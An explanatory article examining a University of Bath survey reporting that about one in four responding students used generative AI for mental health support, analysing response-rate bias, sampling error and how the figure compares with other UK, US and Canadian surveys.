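# The University of Bath survey on students' use of AI for mental health support

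## What is the Bath survey about?

The University of Bath survey is a study of how students at one English university use generative AI, software that produces new text or other content on request, for mental health support. Of the 2,020 Bath students who answered, 25.1 per cent had done so in the previous six months, according to Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026). The study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *JMIR Mental Health*, and the university announced it on 23 November 2026.

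The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that students used AI for advice when distressed, to understand their own mental health, and as a personal therapist or coach. The university said the result raised urgent questions about safety, privacy and support. Press coverage began the same day and continued into December, when Waterman's *One in four students use AI for mental health support* (2026) reported the findings in The Boar, a student newspaper at the University of Warwick. The headlines on all three pieces refer to students in general, but the one-in-four figure describes students at Bath who chose to answer.

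The lead author is Jeffrey Lambert, an associate professor of health psychology in Bath's Department for Health. Lambert (2026) mentioned the central result before the paper came out, in a May blog post titled *From Single-Session Interventions to Scalable Mental Health Support*, which said that around one in four students in recent survey work had used generative AI to support their mental health. Lambert and Maria Loades lead a research group on mood problems in adolescents and young adults. Much of its work concerns digital single-session interventions, short online programmes meant to be useful in one visit, which on average have small positive effects. The group says it is interested in how young people use existing generative AI systems and whether researchers can help make that use safer. The study therefore comes from people who hope digital tools can ease some of the pressure on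 overstretched services, though in the university's announcement Lambert distinguished what such tools could offer from what researchers know about their safety and effectiveness.

### General-purpose and purpose-built chatbots

A chatbot is a program that converses with its user. Current chatbots run on language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text. A model builds each reply piece by piece, using patterns in that text and what the user has typed so far.

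A general-purpose chatbot is one that companies built for any task and did not design or test as a mental health treatment. The University of Bath's student guide, *Thinking about using GenAI for wellbeing support?*, gives OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot as examples. Kieran Phelan, a geographer and senior tutor at the University of Nottingham, wrote about these tools in *When students turn to AI for wellbeing support* (2026), a guest post for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. He said that companies designed Copilot and ChatGPT for productivity, but users increasingly bring them questions about life, wellbeing and feelings.

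A purpose-built chatbot is one designed to give mental health or wellbeing support, and it usually has its own procedures for a crisis. One example is Ash, the subject of *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, a survey about where people seek support once such a product has left the market. The paper notes that tools designed with clinical safeguards face the highest regulatory barriers, while millions of people already seek support from general-purpose products that weren't designed to provide it.

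The two kinds differ in how their makers designed and tested them, so a student who treats ChatGPT as a therapist is still using a general-purpose chatbot.

*Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, an experiment on trust in these chatbots, mentions requests for emotional reassurance, ways of coping, and guidance on whether and how to seek help. In a mild, invented example, a student might type, "I have two essays due on Friday and I keep lying awake worrying about them. Can you help me plan the next three days and suggest a way to wind down tonight?" A typical reply would contain a rough timetable, a breathing exercise and perhaps a suggestion to email a tutor about an extension. Unlike with a leaflet or a web page, the student can then object that the timetable is unrealistic or start to explain what the worry is really about, so a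 request for study advice can turn into a personal conversation within a few messages.

It is not obvious whether a survey should count that exchange as mental health support. Studies in this field word their questions differently, so the term can cover anything from looking up information to using AI as a therapist, depending on the study.

### Where students otherwise find help

Students who look for help most often turn to people they know. The Cibyl Student Mental Health Study 2026, an annual survey of students and recent graduates, asked respondents where they had turned when they were struggling. Wonkhe's *Students are turning to chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reported that 47 per cent named friends, partners or colleagues and 40 per cent named family. Nineteen per cent named school or university medical teams, 18 per cent named a chatbot, and 16 per cent named academic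 or teaching staff.

In the same series, friends, partners and colleagues were at 57 per cent in 2021, family at 44 per cent and medical teams at 22 per cent, but academic staff have risen from 10 per cent. These trends are harder to interpret because the sample changed. Graduates made up 6 per cent of respondents last year and 20 per cent this year, and the share of over-25s rose from about a quarter to nearly half. People who have left university have less reason to see a university medical team, so part of the decline for medical teams may come from the change in who answered.

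The main sources of professional support inside the university are counselling and mental health advice. Counsellors offer talking therapy, often for a short period. *Looking after our students' mental health*, a briefing from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), argues for basing counsellors on campus because they know the pressures of academic life and can use the institution's systems to help a student finish a course. BACP is the counsellors' professional body, so it has an interest in making that argument. Mental health advisers and specialist mentors support students with mental health difficulties through their studies. About 800 advisers and mentors belong to the University Mental Health Advisers Network (UMHAN), according to Spacey in *The AI guidance gap is a mental health problem*.

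Outside the university, most people reach National Health Service (NHS) care through a general practitioner (GP), the British family doctor. According to *Can AI chatbots help support your mental health?*, from the graduate careers service Prospects, a GP can assess students, check for physical causes, write a prescription where appropriate and refer them to other NHS services. For urgent help, students can ring NHS 111 and choose the mental health option, call the Samaritans, text the Shout service or, on some campuses, ring Nightline, a listening service for students. In an emergency, they should call 999 or go to a hospital's accident and emergency department.

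The law gives clinical responsibility to the public health services, while universities are there to support students, not to treat them. In practice, the boundary between these roles is hard to find. University Alliance (2026), which represents a group of British universities, asked a parliamentary inquiry in August for clear guidance on the limits of the university's role and for help in setting baselines for the non-clinical support universities will provide. It also asked for a national template for sharing data between universities and the NHS, and for an NHS pathway designed around students, who move often and can lose access to care as a result. It opposed a statutory duty of care, which its members would carry, arguing that the duty would pull them into quasi-clinical work. Its concern that students can fall between the two systems applies whether or not one supports the duty.

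In the Cibyl study, 17 per cent of students were unaware of any support from their university. One respondent had tried twice to book counselling but found no space and received only links to the university's wellbeing page.

### Demand and waiting times

The best long-run figures on students' need for mental health support come from the Student Academic Experience Survey, a yearly poll of UK undergraduates. King's College London researchers analysed the survey for TASO, a body that gathers evidence on equality in higher education. *Student mental health in 2025* (2026), the resulting report, shows that 18.9 per cent of undergraduates reported a mental health difficulty in 2025, up from 17.9 per cent in 2024 and 6.1 per cent in 2017. Mental health was also the most common reason students gave for considering dropping out, ahead of money.

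The rate has tripled in eight years, but it may now be flattening. The latest rise was not statistically significant, so it could plausibly be due to chance. Cibyl's measure of low mental health fell this year, from 23 to 17 per cent. Jim Dickinson, who wrote the Wonkhe article, doubted that this was a real recovery because the sample had changed. He pointed to a like-for-like question on which 48 per cent now say they worry about their mental health daily or weekly, compared with about 49 per cent last year. These figures suggest that need among students is high but no longer rising as steeply.

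Evidence of demand for services is more limited than evidence of reported difficulty. Phelan noted in the HEPI post that mental health advisers describe caseloads growing in number and complexity, with over half considered "high risk". In a 2024 survey by UMHAN, members raised concerns about NHS waiting times, particularly for autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) assessments and for ADHD medication. Only 92 members replied, 13 per cent of those eligible, so the survey is better evidence of advisers' concerns than of actual waiting times.

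In the academic year 2018/19, before the pandemic, 69,625 students tried to use campus counselling, about one in 16, and they waited 2.5 weeks on average between referral and treatment, according to Education Business' *One in 16 university students accessing counselling*. The think tank Parliament Street obtained these sector-wide figures through freedom of information requests. Universities differed widely, and at two of them more than a fifth of all students had sought counselling. These figures are too old to describe the current situation. More recently, BACP's *Year of impact 2025 to 2026* reported that 36 per cent of therapists, not only those at universities, described demand at their practice in 2025 as over capacity, so they kept a waiting list or sent clients elsewhere.

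According to BACP's campus briefing, waits for university counselling are generally shorter than those for mental health services in NHS primary care. But two and a half weeks is still a long wait for someone who cannot sleep tonight, and a chatbot answers immediately.

The voluntary services that cover nights and weekends have also had problems. The Nightline Association, which provided quality assurance and central support for dozens of student listening services, has closed. TASO cited the closure and dramatic changes at the Samaritans as signs that voluntary support for acute need is shrinking or at risk. Individual Nightlines can continue without the association, but with less support.

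### Terms used in the research

Research on students and chatbots relies on a handful of statistical ideas, and several of the disagreements in it turn on them.

Prevalence is the share of a group that reports a behaviour within a stated period. If 25 students in a group of 100 used AI for mental health support in the past six months, the six-month prevalence is 25 per cent. To interpret that figure, a reader needs to know the group, the period and the wording of the question. More students will say yes if asked whether they have *ever* used AI this way than if asked about the past six months, and more will say yes if the question includes looking up the symptoms of anxiety than if it covers only therapy-like conversation.

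The response rate is the share of people invited to a survey who took part. A low rate does not by itself make a result wrong, but it creates a risk of non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from those who do not. Students who have talked to a chatbot about their mood might be more likely than others to open a survey on that subject, which would make the estimated prevalence too high. The estimate could also be too low if students in real distress ignore such emails. Researchers can correct for some of this by weighting, which counts the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. The Student Academic Experience Survey, whose response rate is around 10 per cent, is weighted for gender, ethnicity, year of study and where students come from. Such weighting cannot correct for differences in something for which no population figures exist, such as willingness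 to confide in a chatbot.

A cross-sectional survey questions people once, so it can show that two things occur together but not whether one caused the other. If such a survey found more chatbot use among students with low wellbeing, the reason could be that unhappy students seek out chatbots, that heavy use makes students unhappier, or that loneliness leads to both.

To express how strongly two things go together, researchers often use an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not, and the odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. Take an invented case in which 40 of 100 students with low wellbeing use AI for support, and 20 of 100 other students do:

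- odds in the first group: 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67
- odds in the second group: 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25
- odds ratio: 0.67 ÷ 0.25 = about 2.7

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a figure above 1 means the outcome is more common in the first group. The ratio is easy to mistake for how many times as likely the outcome is. In this example the odds ratio is 2.7, but the first group is only twice as likely to use AI (40 per cent against 20). The gap between these two figures widens as the behaviour becomes more common. Many studies report an adjusted odds ratio, which uses a statistical model to hold other traits, such as age or gender, constant, but the model can adjust only for traits the researchers recorded.

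Researchers can test cause directly with a randomised trial, in which they assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison, such as a wellbeing chatbot now or a place on a waiting list for it. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, so the researchers can attribute a later difference in outcome to the treatment. Their conclusions still depend on the comparison. If students with a chatbot do better than students on a waiting list, the chatbot worked better than waiting, but a self-help booklet or a conversation with a friend might have helped as much.

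## What did the survey find, and how far can the figure be trusted?

The Bath study was a cross-sectional survey, so it can give an idea of how many students use AI for mental health support and which students they are, but not whether the support helped them. The university offered the survey to all its students, as Waterman reported, and 2,020 took part. According to the University of Bath, that was 9.1 per cent of those it invited.

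The 25.1 per cent figure is a good description of the 2,020 students who responded, but it is much less certain for Bath's students as a whole, because about nine in ten did not respond.

### What respondents reported

The 25.1 per cent covers several activities, from seeking advice when distressed to using AI as a personal therapist or coach. *IA y salud mental*, an article on the study from the Spanish science site RexMolón, also mentions students who were simply looking for information. A student could do more than one of these, so the shares for each need not add up to 25.1 per cent.

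Waterman reported that 8.6 per cent of respondents saw the AI as a personal therapist or coach, the use that most resembles therapy. RexMolón also described the percentages for each kind of use as shares of everyone surveyed, not just of AI users. On that reading, about 174 students used AI as a therapist or coach; if the figure were a share of AI users, the number would be only about 43. The 174 made up about a third of the AI users. The other two thirds counted towards the "one in four" because they used AI for something less like therapy, such as asking for advice on a bad day or reading up on anxiety.

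Use was highest among students with very low wellbeing, more than a third of whom had used AI for mental health support. In its announcement, the university did not name the wellbeing scale or give the score that counted as very low, and it gave no odds ratio. The overall rate was 25.1 per cent, so the rate among the other students must have been lower, and the gap between the two groups must be at least eight percentage points. One third corresponds to odds of 0.5 and 25.1 per cent to odds of about 0.34, so the odds ratio must be at least about 1.5 before any adjustment for other traits. It could be well above that, depending on how large the very low group was and how far above a third its rate was.

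That is a real difference, but "more than a third" presumably means that most students with very low wellbeing had not used AI in this way. The survey also doesn't show whether low wellbeing leads students to use AI this way or something else explains the link.

AI use was also more common among students who had declared a disability, but the university didn't say by how much. Some students with a disability don't declare it and would be counted in the comparison group. If they use AI at a similar rate to students who do declare one, the measured difference is smaller than the real one. British universities also count long-term mental health conditions as disabilities, so this group probably overlaps with the students who had very low wellbeing. Without an adjusted odds ratio, it is hard to tell whether these are two findings or largely the same one.

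### A small gap in the numbers

RexMolón put the number of AI users at 503, which is 24.9 per cent of 2,020. Times Higher Education gave 25.1 per cent, which would be 507 or 508 users.

Missing answers would explain the gap. Researchers often calculate a percentage from only the people who answered the question. The 503 users would make up 25.1 per cent if between 2,001 and 2,007 students answered the question about AI, which means 13 to 19 skipped it. That is quite plausible in a survey of this size, but neither the university nor RexMolón gave the number who answered, so this explanation is a guess.

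The students who skipped the question make little difference to the figure. The share among all 2,020 students would be 24.9 per cent if none of them had used AI, and at most 25.8 per cent if all of them had.

### Sampling error

Two kinds of error could make the survey figure differ from the true figure for the campus. One is sampling error, which pollsters usually report as a margin of error. It occurs because a random sample will, by chance, contain slightly too many or too few people of a given kind.

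The size of this error depends on the share itself, *p*, and on the number of people in the sample, *n*:

- standard error: √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.251 × 0.749 ÷ 2,020) = 0.0096
- margin at 95 per cent confidence: 1.96 × 0.0096 = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points
- interval: 23.2 to 27.0 per cent

If researchers drew many random samples of this size and calculated an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true share. The same formula gives an interval of 7.4 to 9.8 per cent for the share of students who used AI as a therapist or coach.

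The survey had 2,020 respondents in total, but estimates for smaller groups of students are less precise. In a hypothetical group of 300 students with very low wellbeing, 35 per cent of whom used AI, the margin of error would be more than five percentage points in either direction.

The sampling error for the main figure is small, with an interval of 23.2 to 27.0 per cent. But the formula for this interval assumes a random sample, whereas Bath invited all students and let them decide whether to answer. The interval therefore accounts only for chance variation, and not for the possibility that the students who answered were unrepresentative.

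A larger survey of the same kind would not fix non-response bias. With more than 2,000 students, the sample is already large enough that chance is not a major worry, and four times as many responses would have halved the margin of error to about one point. But if students who use AI were more willing to answer than other students, the larger survey would have had the same bias.

### What the missing nine in ten could change

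If 2,020 people were 9.1 per cent of those invited, the university invited about 22,200 students, and some 20,200 of them did not take part. The true figure for the campus is a weighted average of the rate among the students who answered and the rate among those who did not:

campus rate = (0.091 × 25.1) + (0.909 × rate among non-respondents)

The first part of the sum comes to 2.3 percentage points. The rest depends on the people who did not respond, about whom the survey has no information. If they use AI at half the respondents' rate, their rate is 12.55 per cent, and the campus figure is 2.3 + 11.4 = 13.7 per cent. The table shows this case and several others.

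| If non-respondents use AI for support at... | their rate is... | the campus figure is... | and the number of students is about... |
|---|---|---|---|
| a third of the respondents' rate | 8.4% | 9.9% | 2,200 |
| half the respondents' rate | 12.6% | 13.7% | 3,000 |
| the same rate | 25.1% | 25.1% | 5,600 |
| a rate a quarter higher | 31.4% | 30.8% | 6,800 |

These are scenarios, not estimates, and the result depends heavily on the rate assumed for students who didn't respond. The campus figure is about one in seven if their rate is half that of respondents, and nearly one in three if it is a quarter higher.

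Even a small difference between respondents and non-respondents could matter. If the rate among non-respondents were 23 per cent, two points below the respondents' rate, the campus figure would be at the bottom of the sampling interval, and any larger gap would put it outside.

Assuming that non-respondents used AI for support at half the rate of respondents is less extreme than it may sound. Suppose that students who had used AI for support were twice as likely to take part as students who had not. To match the Bath results, about 16 per cent of users and 8 per cent of non-users would have had to answer, and the true campus figure would be 14.4 per cent. The great majority of both groups would have ignored the invitation, with eight more out of every 100 users than out of every 100 non-users choosing to answer.

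A smaller difference in response rates would also change the estimate. If users were one and a half times as likely as non-users to answer, the campus figure would be 18.3 per cent. If they were three quarters as likely, it would be 30.9 per cent.

The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. If 80 per cent of students had answered and 25.1 per cent of them had used AI, the figure for the whole campus would be between 20.1 per cent, if no non-respondents had used it, and 40.1 per cent, if all of them had. At Bath, the same calculation gives a range of 2.3 to 93.2 per cent. Both extremes are implausible, but the data alone cannot rule them out.

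Low response rates are common in student surveys, because students receive many surveys and ignore most of them. The national Student Academic Experience Survey has a response rate about as low as this one's. Peer review doesn't remove the problem, because reviewers can check whether researchers have described a low response rate honestly but can't supply the missing answers.

### Which way the bias may run

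How far the figure can be trusted depends heavily on what the invitation told students. If it mentioned AI, students who used AI would have had a particular reason to respond, whereas a survey described as being only about wellbeing would have appealed to a broader range of students.

The university's announcement did not name the survey. One possible source is the Be Well Survey, which asks students every year about their mental health and the support they receive. The university and the Students' Union run it jointly and send it to all students, according to the University of Bath's student page *Take part in the Be Well Survey*. The university shares anonymised data with researchers, according to its staff page *Promote the Be Well Survey to Students*. The 2025 round was open from 20 October to 9 November, which also fits the timing, since Lambert was already mentioning the one-in-four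 result in May 2026.

Those details make the Be Well Survey a plausible source, but they don't confirm that it was the one used. According to the University of Bath's *Be Well Survey questions* page, only people on the university's network or with a university login can see the full questionnaire. The information below about the invitation therefore applies to the AI study only if the two surveys are the same.

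The page for students listed the subjects of the Be Well Survey as life at the moment, drug use, wellbeing, mental health, experience of harassment, and university support. AI was not on the list, so a student deciding whether to take part would have had no obvious reason to think the survey was about chatbots.

In *ChatGPT for mental health support*, by contrast, Daswani, Koo and colleagues at the University of British Columbia in Canada surveyed students after telling them that the researchers wanted to know how they used ChatGPT and other AI tools for academic purposes and mental health support. A student who has never asked a chatbot a personal question has less reason to continue after reading that. If Bath's data came from the Be Well Survey, its figure is less exposed to this self-selection bias.

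The sample could still be biased towards students with an interest in mental health. Someone who has struggled during the past year has more reason to spend ten to fifteen minutes answering questions about wellbeing and support. Students with very low wellbeing used AI more, so having too many of them in the sample would push the figure up.

By itself, though, this effect is probably modest. In an invented example, a quarter of respondents have very low wellbeing, and 36 per cent of them use AI, compared with 21.5 per cent of the other respondents. The overall rate is then 25.1 per cent, as at Bath. If only 15 per cent of all students on campus have very low wellbeing, and the rates of AI use in each group are the same, the campus figure is 23.7 per cent. The survey would then overstate the share of students with very low wellbeing by two thirds, but AI use by only about one and a half points.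 For the campus figure to be as low as 13.7 per cent, AI users would have to be more likely to respond than non-users with similar wellbeing. That is possible, for instance if people who use chatbots for support are also more open about their mental health in general, but it is a stronger assumption.

The university also took steps that should have drawn in students with no special interest in the subject. It told students they could take part even if they had never used student support, and it asked staff to encourage participation whatever a student's experience of mental health. Everyone who completed the survey entered a draw for one cash prize of £500, two of £100 and two of £50. If this was the survey behind the study, about nine in ten students still did not take part.

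There are also reasons to expect an undercount. Students in serious distress may ignore emails from their university. Staff could promote the survey in tutorials and seminars, but only to students who turned up. Students had to enter their university username and student number to open the Be Well Survey. The university promised confidentiality and anonymised the answers, except where a response raised a serious concern that the student might be a danger to themselves or others. This exception may put off a student who talks to a chatbot because they do not want the university to know how they feel. Such a student might ignore the survey, or take part but skip the question, since all the questions were optional.

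The survey seems somewhat more likely to have overcounted than undercounted, because surveys about mental health tend to appeal most to people who have some experience of it. But that is a judgement about how people generally behave, and there is no direct evidence about the Bath students who did not answer. Nor is it a reason to prefer the 13.7 per cent scenario to, say, 20 per cent.

The university could get better evidence without a huge survey. It could compare respondents with its own records, for example on age, course and declared disability, and weight the results to match, though this would correct only for traits in those records. A more direct check would be to select a few hundred students at random and follow up until nearly all had answered. With 300 students and a rate of about 25 per cent, the sampling margin would be around five points, much wider than for the 2,020 volunteers.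 The result would still be a better guide to the campus, because there would be far fewer non-respondents to make assumptions about.

### Comparisons hold up better than the total

Non-response distorts some of the study's other results less. Suppose that, across the whole campus, 20 per cent of students with very low wellbeing use AI for support and 10 per cent of other students do. The odds of using AI are then 0.25 and 0.11, and the odds ratio is 2.25. Suppose also that in both groups, AI users are twice as likely as non-users to answer the survey. Among respondents, the odds double to 0.50 and 0.22. The survey's estimates of AI use would be 33 per cent and 18 per cent, both much too high, but the odds ratio would still be 2.25.

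The finding that students with very low wellbeing use AI more could be sound even if the 25.1 per cent figure is too high. But the comparison would be distorted if AI use affected willingness to answer the survey differently in students with very low wellbeing than in other students. Unhappy students who use AI might be especially eager to describe their experience, which would make the link look stronger than it is. If they were especially reluctant, it would look weaker. The comparison still needs an assumption about non-respondents, but a less demanding one than the campus-wide figure does.

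### One university, one question and six months

The survey covered a single university, so even a perfectly accurate result would not be a figure for Britain. The researchers cautioned that it may not represent students across the UK. Bath advertises a place in the top ten of three national league tables, so its students are unlikely to be a cross-section of the country's. Weighting the results by age or gender would not solve this, because it cannot adjust for whatever is particular to Bath, including the support available on campus. The researchers are now preparing a national study at several universities.

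The figure is based on students' own reports, so it also depends on how they understood the question. A student who asked ChatGPT for help with two deadlines and a bad night's sleep might reasonably answer yes or no. The university described the finding as use of AI "for mental health support", while RexMolón described it more broadly as use for matters related to mental health, which could include looking up a symptom or a medicine out of curiosity. Differences in wording and in who took part probably help explain why estimates of this behaviour vary so much. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which the share of AI users who use it for mental health ranges from 3 to 70 per cent.

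Some students may also not have admitted to using a chatbot in this way, even in a confidential survey. Others may have forgotten a short conversation from five months earlier, or counted one from before the six-month period. The first two errors would lower the figure and the third would raise it, but the survey can't show whether they cancel out.

The 25.1 per cent figure also includes every student who used AI for mental health support even once in the six months, so it does not measure how often students used it or how much they depended on it. A student who typed one question during an anxious evening counts the same as one who talks to a chatbot every night. Someone planning a university service would want to know how many students are in each group, since occasional and daily use would pose different problems.

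The time of year may matter too. If the data came from the 2025 Be Well Survey, the six months before it ran from late April or early May and would have covered the summer exams and the long vacation, when many students live at home. Students who had just started their degrees would have spent most of that period away from Bath, so some of what they reported would have happened before they had access to any university support.

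The students' answers were at least six months old when the university announced the result in November, because Lambert had already referred to it in May 2026. If the students answered in autumn 2025, the figure was about a year old. AI products and habits can change considerably in that time, so the current rate may well be different.

### The headline and the finding

The headline of the university's announcement, "One in four students turn to AI for mental health support", is too broad. The line below it narrows the claim to students "surveyed". The opening sentence is accurate and more specific still, limiting the claim to students who responded to a University of Bath survey and what they said they had done in the previous six months.

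Press coverage followed much the same pattern. Times Higher Education referred to one in four students without qualification in its first sentence and named Bath in the next. RexMolón also used a general headline, but referred to participants at Bath in the first paragraph. Waterman opened with the general claim and later gave the 9.1 per cent response rate, warning that the study may not represent all students or those at other universities. Readers who saw only the headline would reasonably have taken the figure for a national statistic, although each article went on to say where it came from.

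The phrase "turn to" also suggests that students go to AI when they need help, and perhaps go there first. Times Higher Education went further, stating in its subheading that students with the lowest wellbeing were more likely to "rely on" the tools. The published results are about use, which implies much less than reliance. A student who used a chatbot once, found it useless and rang a friend would still be among the 25.1 per cent.

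About a quarter of the Bath students who answered the survey said they had used generative AI for mental health support at least once in six months, which is less striking than the headline suggests. Applying this figure to all Bath students means assuming that those who did not answer are similar to those who did. Applying it to all British students means also assuming that other universities are similar to Bath.

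If respondents answered truthfully, at least 500 or so students at Bath had recently used AI for mental health support, including at least 170 or so who had used it as a therapist or coach. These minimums depend on neither assumption, and they hold even if none of the other 20,200 students did the same. They may be more useful than the percentage to a university deciding whether to give its students advice about chatbots.

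## Do other surveys find the same?

Most surveys with similar questions and respondents of similar age found figures between about 15 and 25 per cent, so Bath's 25.1 per cent is at the high end of that range. The range across all surveys is much wider. In a large study of English schools, under 3 per cent of pupils reported using AI for mental health support, while in a Canadian survey two thirds of university students did. Much of the gap comes from differences in whom the researchers asked, how they recruited them and what they counted as support.

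*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports the nearest British equivalent, a poll of undergraduates for HEPI. Two other British studies cover younger people. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) analyses a survey of English secondary schools, and the Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* gives results for teenagers in England and Wales.

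*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people aged 12 to 21 in the United States. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that much the same team ran later in 2025. The Canadian figure comes from the University of British Columbia survey, *ChatGPT for mental health support*. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, covers UK adults in general.

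| Survey | Population and age | Sample, recruitment and dates | What it asked about, and over what period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bath | Students at one English university | 2,020; university invited all students; before May 2026 | Generative AI for mental health support; past six months | 25.1% |
| Stephenson and Armstrong | Full-time UK undergraduates | 1,054; polling company, weighted; December 2025 | AI for "friendship, company, advice or tackling loneliness"; this academic year | 15% (and 8% for AI-only counselling or therapy) |
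| McBain and colleagues, first survey | US, ages 12 to 21 | 1,058; random household panels, weighted; February to March 2025 | Advice or help from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous; ever | 13.1% (22.2% at ages 18 to 21) |
| McBain and colleagues, follow-up | US, ages 12 to 21 | 1,009; random household panel, weighted; November 2025 | Mental health advice from an AI chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed; ever | 19.2% (24.1% at ages 18 to 21) |
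| Okechukwu and colleagues | Pupils in England, mainly 11 to 18 | 24,132; volunteer schools, in school hours; February to May 2025 | AI as one of many sources of mental health support; past year | 2.7% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | England and Wales, ages 13 to 17 | Nearly 11,000; annual survey | AI chatbots as online mental health support; past year | 25% |
| *ChatGPT for mental health support* | Students at a Canadian university, 18 and over | 392; regular AI users only; before November 2025 | ChatGPT or similar for mental health support; ever | 66% |
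| Ofcom | UK adults, 16 and over | 7,533; online panels and face-to-face interviews; September to November 2025 | AI tools for "conversational purposes"; current use | 12% of AI users, or about 6.5% of all adults |

### The surveys closest to Bath's

Of the other surveys, HEPI's poll covers the population most similar to the Bath survey's. Savanta, a polling company, questioned the undergraduates and weighted their answers by traits such as gender, type of institution and year of study. Kortext, which sells AI study tools, sponsors the series. Students marked the purposes they had used AI for that academic year on a list that included generating text, translating and writing code. Ninety-five per cent had used it for something.

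Stephenson and Armstrong added three options on wellbeing for 2026. Besides the 15 per cent who used AI for friendship, company, advice or loneliness, 8 per cent had used counselling or therapy solely from AI, and 4 per cent partly from AI. Students could choose more than one option, so the share who chose at least one is between 15 per cent, if everyone in the two smaller groups also chose the first option, and 27 per cent, if nobody chose more than one.

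Bath's 25.1 per cent falls near the top of that range. HEPI's question covered a shorter period, about three months of the academic year for a student answering in December. Its wording could also raise or lower its figure relative to Bath's. "Advice" could include advice on a tenancy agreement, while a student who had only looked up the symptoms of anxiety would count in Bath's survey but might not choose any of HEPI's options.

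The two surveys agree most closely on the use that most resembles therapy. In the Bath survey, 8.6 per cent of respondents used AI as a personal therapist or coach, compared with HEPI's 8 per cent for AI-only counselling or therapy. Coaching is a looser idea than counselling, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the surveys recruited their samples in different ways and got nearly the same result on the question that leaves the least room for interpretation.

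HEPI also asked students how AI affected their loneliness. About 21 per cent said it made them less lonely, 20 per cent said it made them more lonely, and 59 per cent reported no effect. The 41 per cent who felt some effect far exceeded the 15 per cent who used AI for company or advice. Some of those who felt an effect but didn't use AI this way were probably describing a side effect of studying with it. A few students wrote that they now worked alone instead of going to the library or talking to other students. A survey that asked how AI affects students' wellbeing would therefore get a much larger number than an equally accurate survey that asked whether they use it for support.

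The American surveys match Bath's population less closely, because not everyone aged 18 to 21 is a student, but they are a better check on non-response. McBain and colleagues recruited from panels of randomly selected households, and about half of the young people they contacted took part, rising to 58.4 per cent in the follow-up. Because these response rates are several times Bath's, the results depend much less on assumptions about people who did not respond. Among those aged 18 to 21, 22.2 per cent in the first survey and 24.1 per cent in the follow-up said they had used AI for mental health support.

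Those figures are close to Bath's, but they include anyone who had *ever* asked AI for such advice, so the rate for a six-month period would be lower. They are also imprecise, with a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points for the first survey, which had only 147 respondents aged 18 to 21, and nearly five for the follow-up, which had 322. Weighting would widen both margins a little.

Two other student surveys found a lower rate than Bath's, 18 per cent in each. One is the Cibyl study of UK students and recent graduates, and the other is a study of US college students described in Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health*. Others found much higher rates. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports that two in five people aged 18 to 24 in the UK have used an AI companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support. That survey focused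 on companions and found that four in five young people had interacted with one, so it probably used the term broadly. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports 40 per cent in a group of first-year applied psychology students, who may be more interested than most in trying a chatbot for mental health support.

The surveys with the broadest samples and the most comparable questions therefore suggest that between 15 and 25 per cent of students use AI for mental health support, depending on the period covered and what counts as use. This makes the lowest scenarios for Bath less likely. A campus rate of 13.7 per cent, for instance, would be below even HEPI's figure for a shorter period. A rate of 18 per cent would fit the other surveys well, and would require only that AI users were about one and a half times as likely as other students to answer. But the rate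 at Bath could actually be higher than elsewhere, and national surveys cannot show whether it is.

### How a survey reaches two thirds

The *ChatGPT for mental health support* questionnaire differed from Bath's survey in four ways that could have raised its result. It included only students who had used AI tools at least once a month in the past year, announced its subject, asked whether students had ever used AI for support, and defined support broadly.

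Restricting the sample to AI users makes little difference among students. If 95 per cent of students use AI, as in HEPI's poll, including the other 5 per cent would lower a figure of 66 per cent to about 63. The true effect would be somewhat larger, because some students use AI less than once a month, but it could not explain the 40-point gap with Bath's figure.

Announcing the subject could matter much more. Besides the introduction, which named mental health support as a topic, the consent form mentioned questions about emotional health and difficult periods. Of the 392 who took part, 259 had used AI for mental health support and 133 had not, a ratio of almost two to one. How much the announcement must have distorted the sample depends on the true rate among eligible students:

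- if the true rate was 50 per cent, students who had used AI for support were about twice as likely to take part as those who had not
- if it was 40 per cent, they were about three times as likely
- if it was 25 per cent, they were nearly six times as likely

A twofold or even threefold difference is quite believable for a survey that names its subject. A sixfold difference is harder to believe, especially as the consent form said that students did not need to have used AI for mental health. So recruitment probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and the question itself must have added to it.

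The researchers told students that mental health support included asking ChatGPT how to cope with stress or look after their emotional health, as well as looking up information about mental health. On that definition, a student who once asked for tips on calming down before an exam should answer yes. The question also had no time limit, and a later question on frequency offered "rare" as an answer. Two thirds is believable as the share of interested, regular AI users who have ever done any of these things, but it is a poor estimate of the share of all students who rely on a chatbot when they are struggling.

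### How a survey falls below 3 per cent

The English school figure comes from the OxWell Student Survey, which University of Oxford researchers run in secondary schools and further education colleges. Local authorities invited the schools in their areas, mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, so they were not a random sample of English schools. Within each school, though, pupils had less opportunity to select themselves than the Bath students did, because they answered during the school day. Of the eligible pupils who logged in, 89 per cent agreed to take part. A quarter of these did not reach the question about AI. Of the 24,132 who did, 662 said they had used AI for mental health support in the past year.

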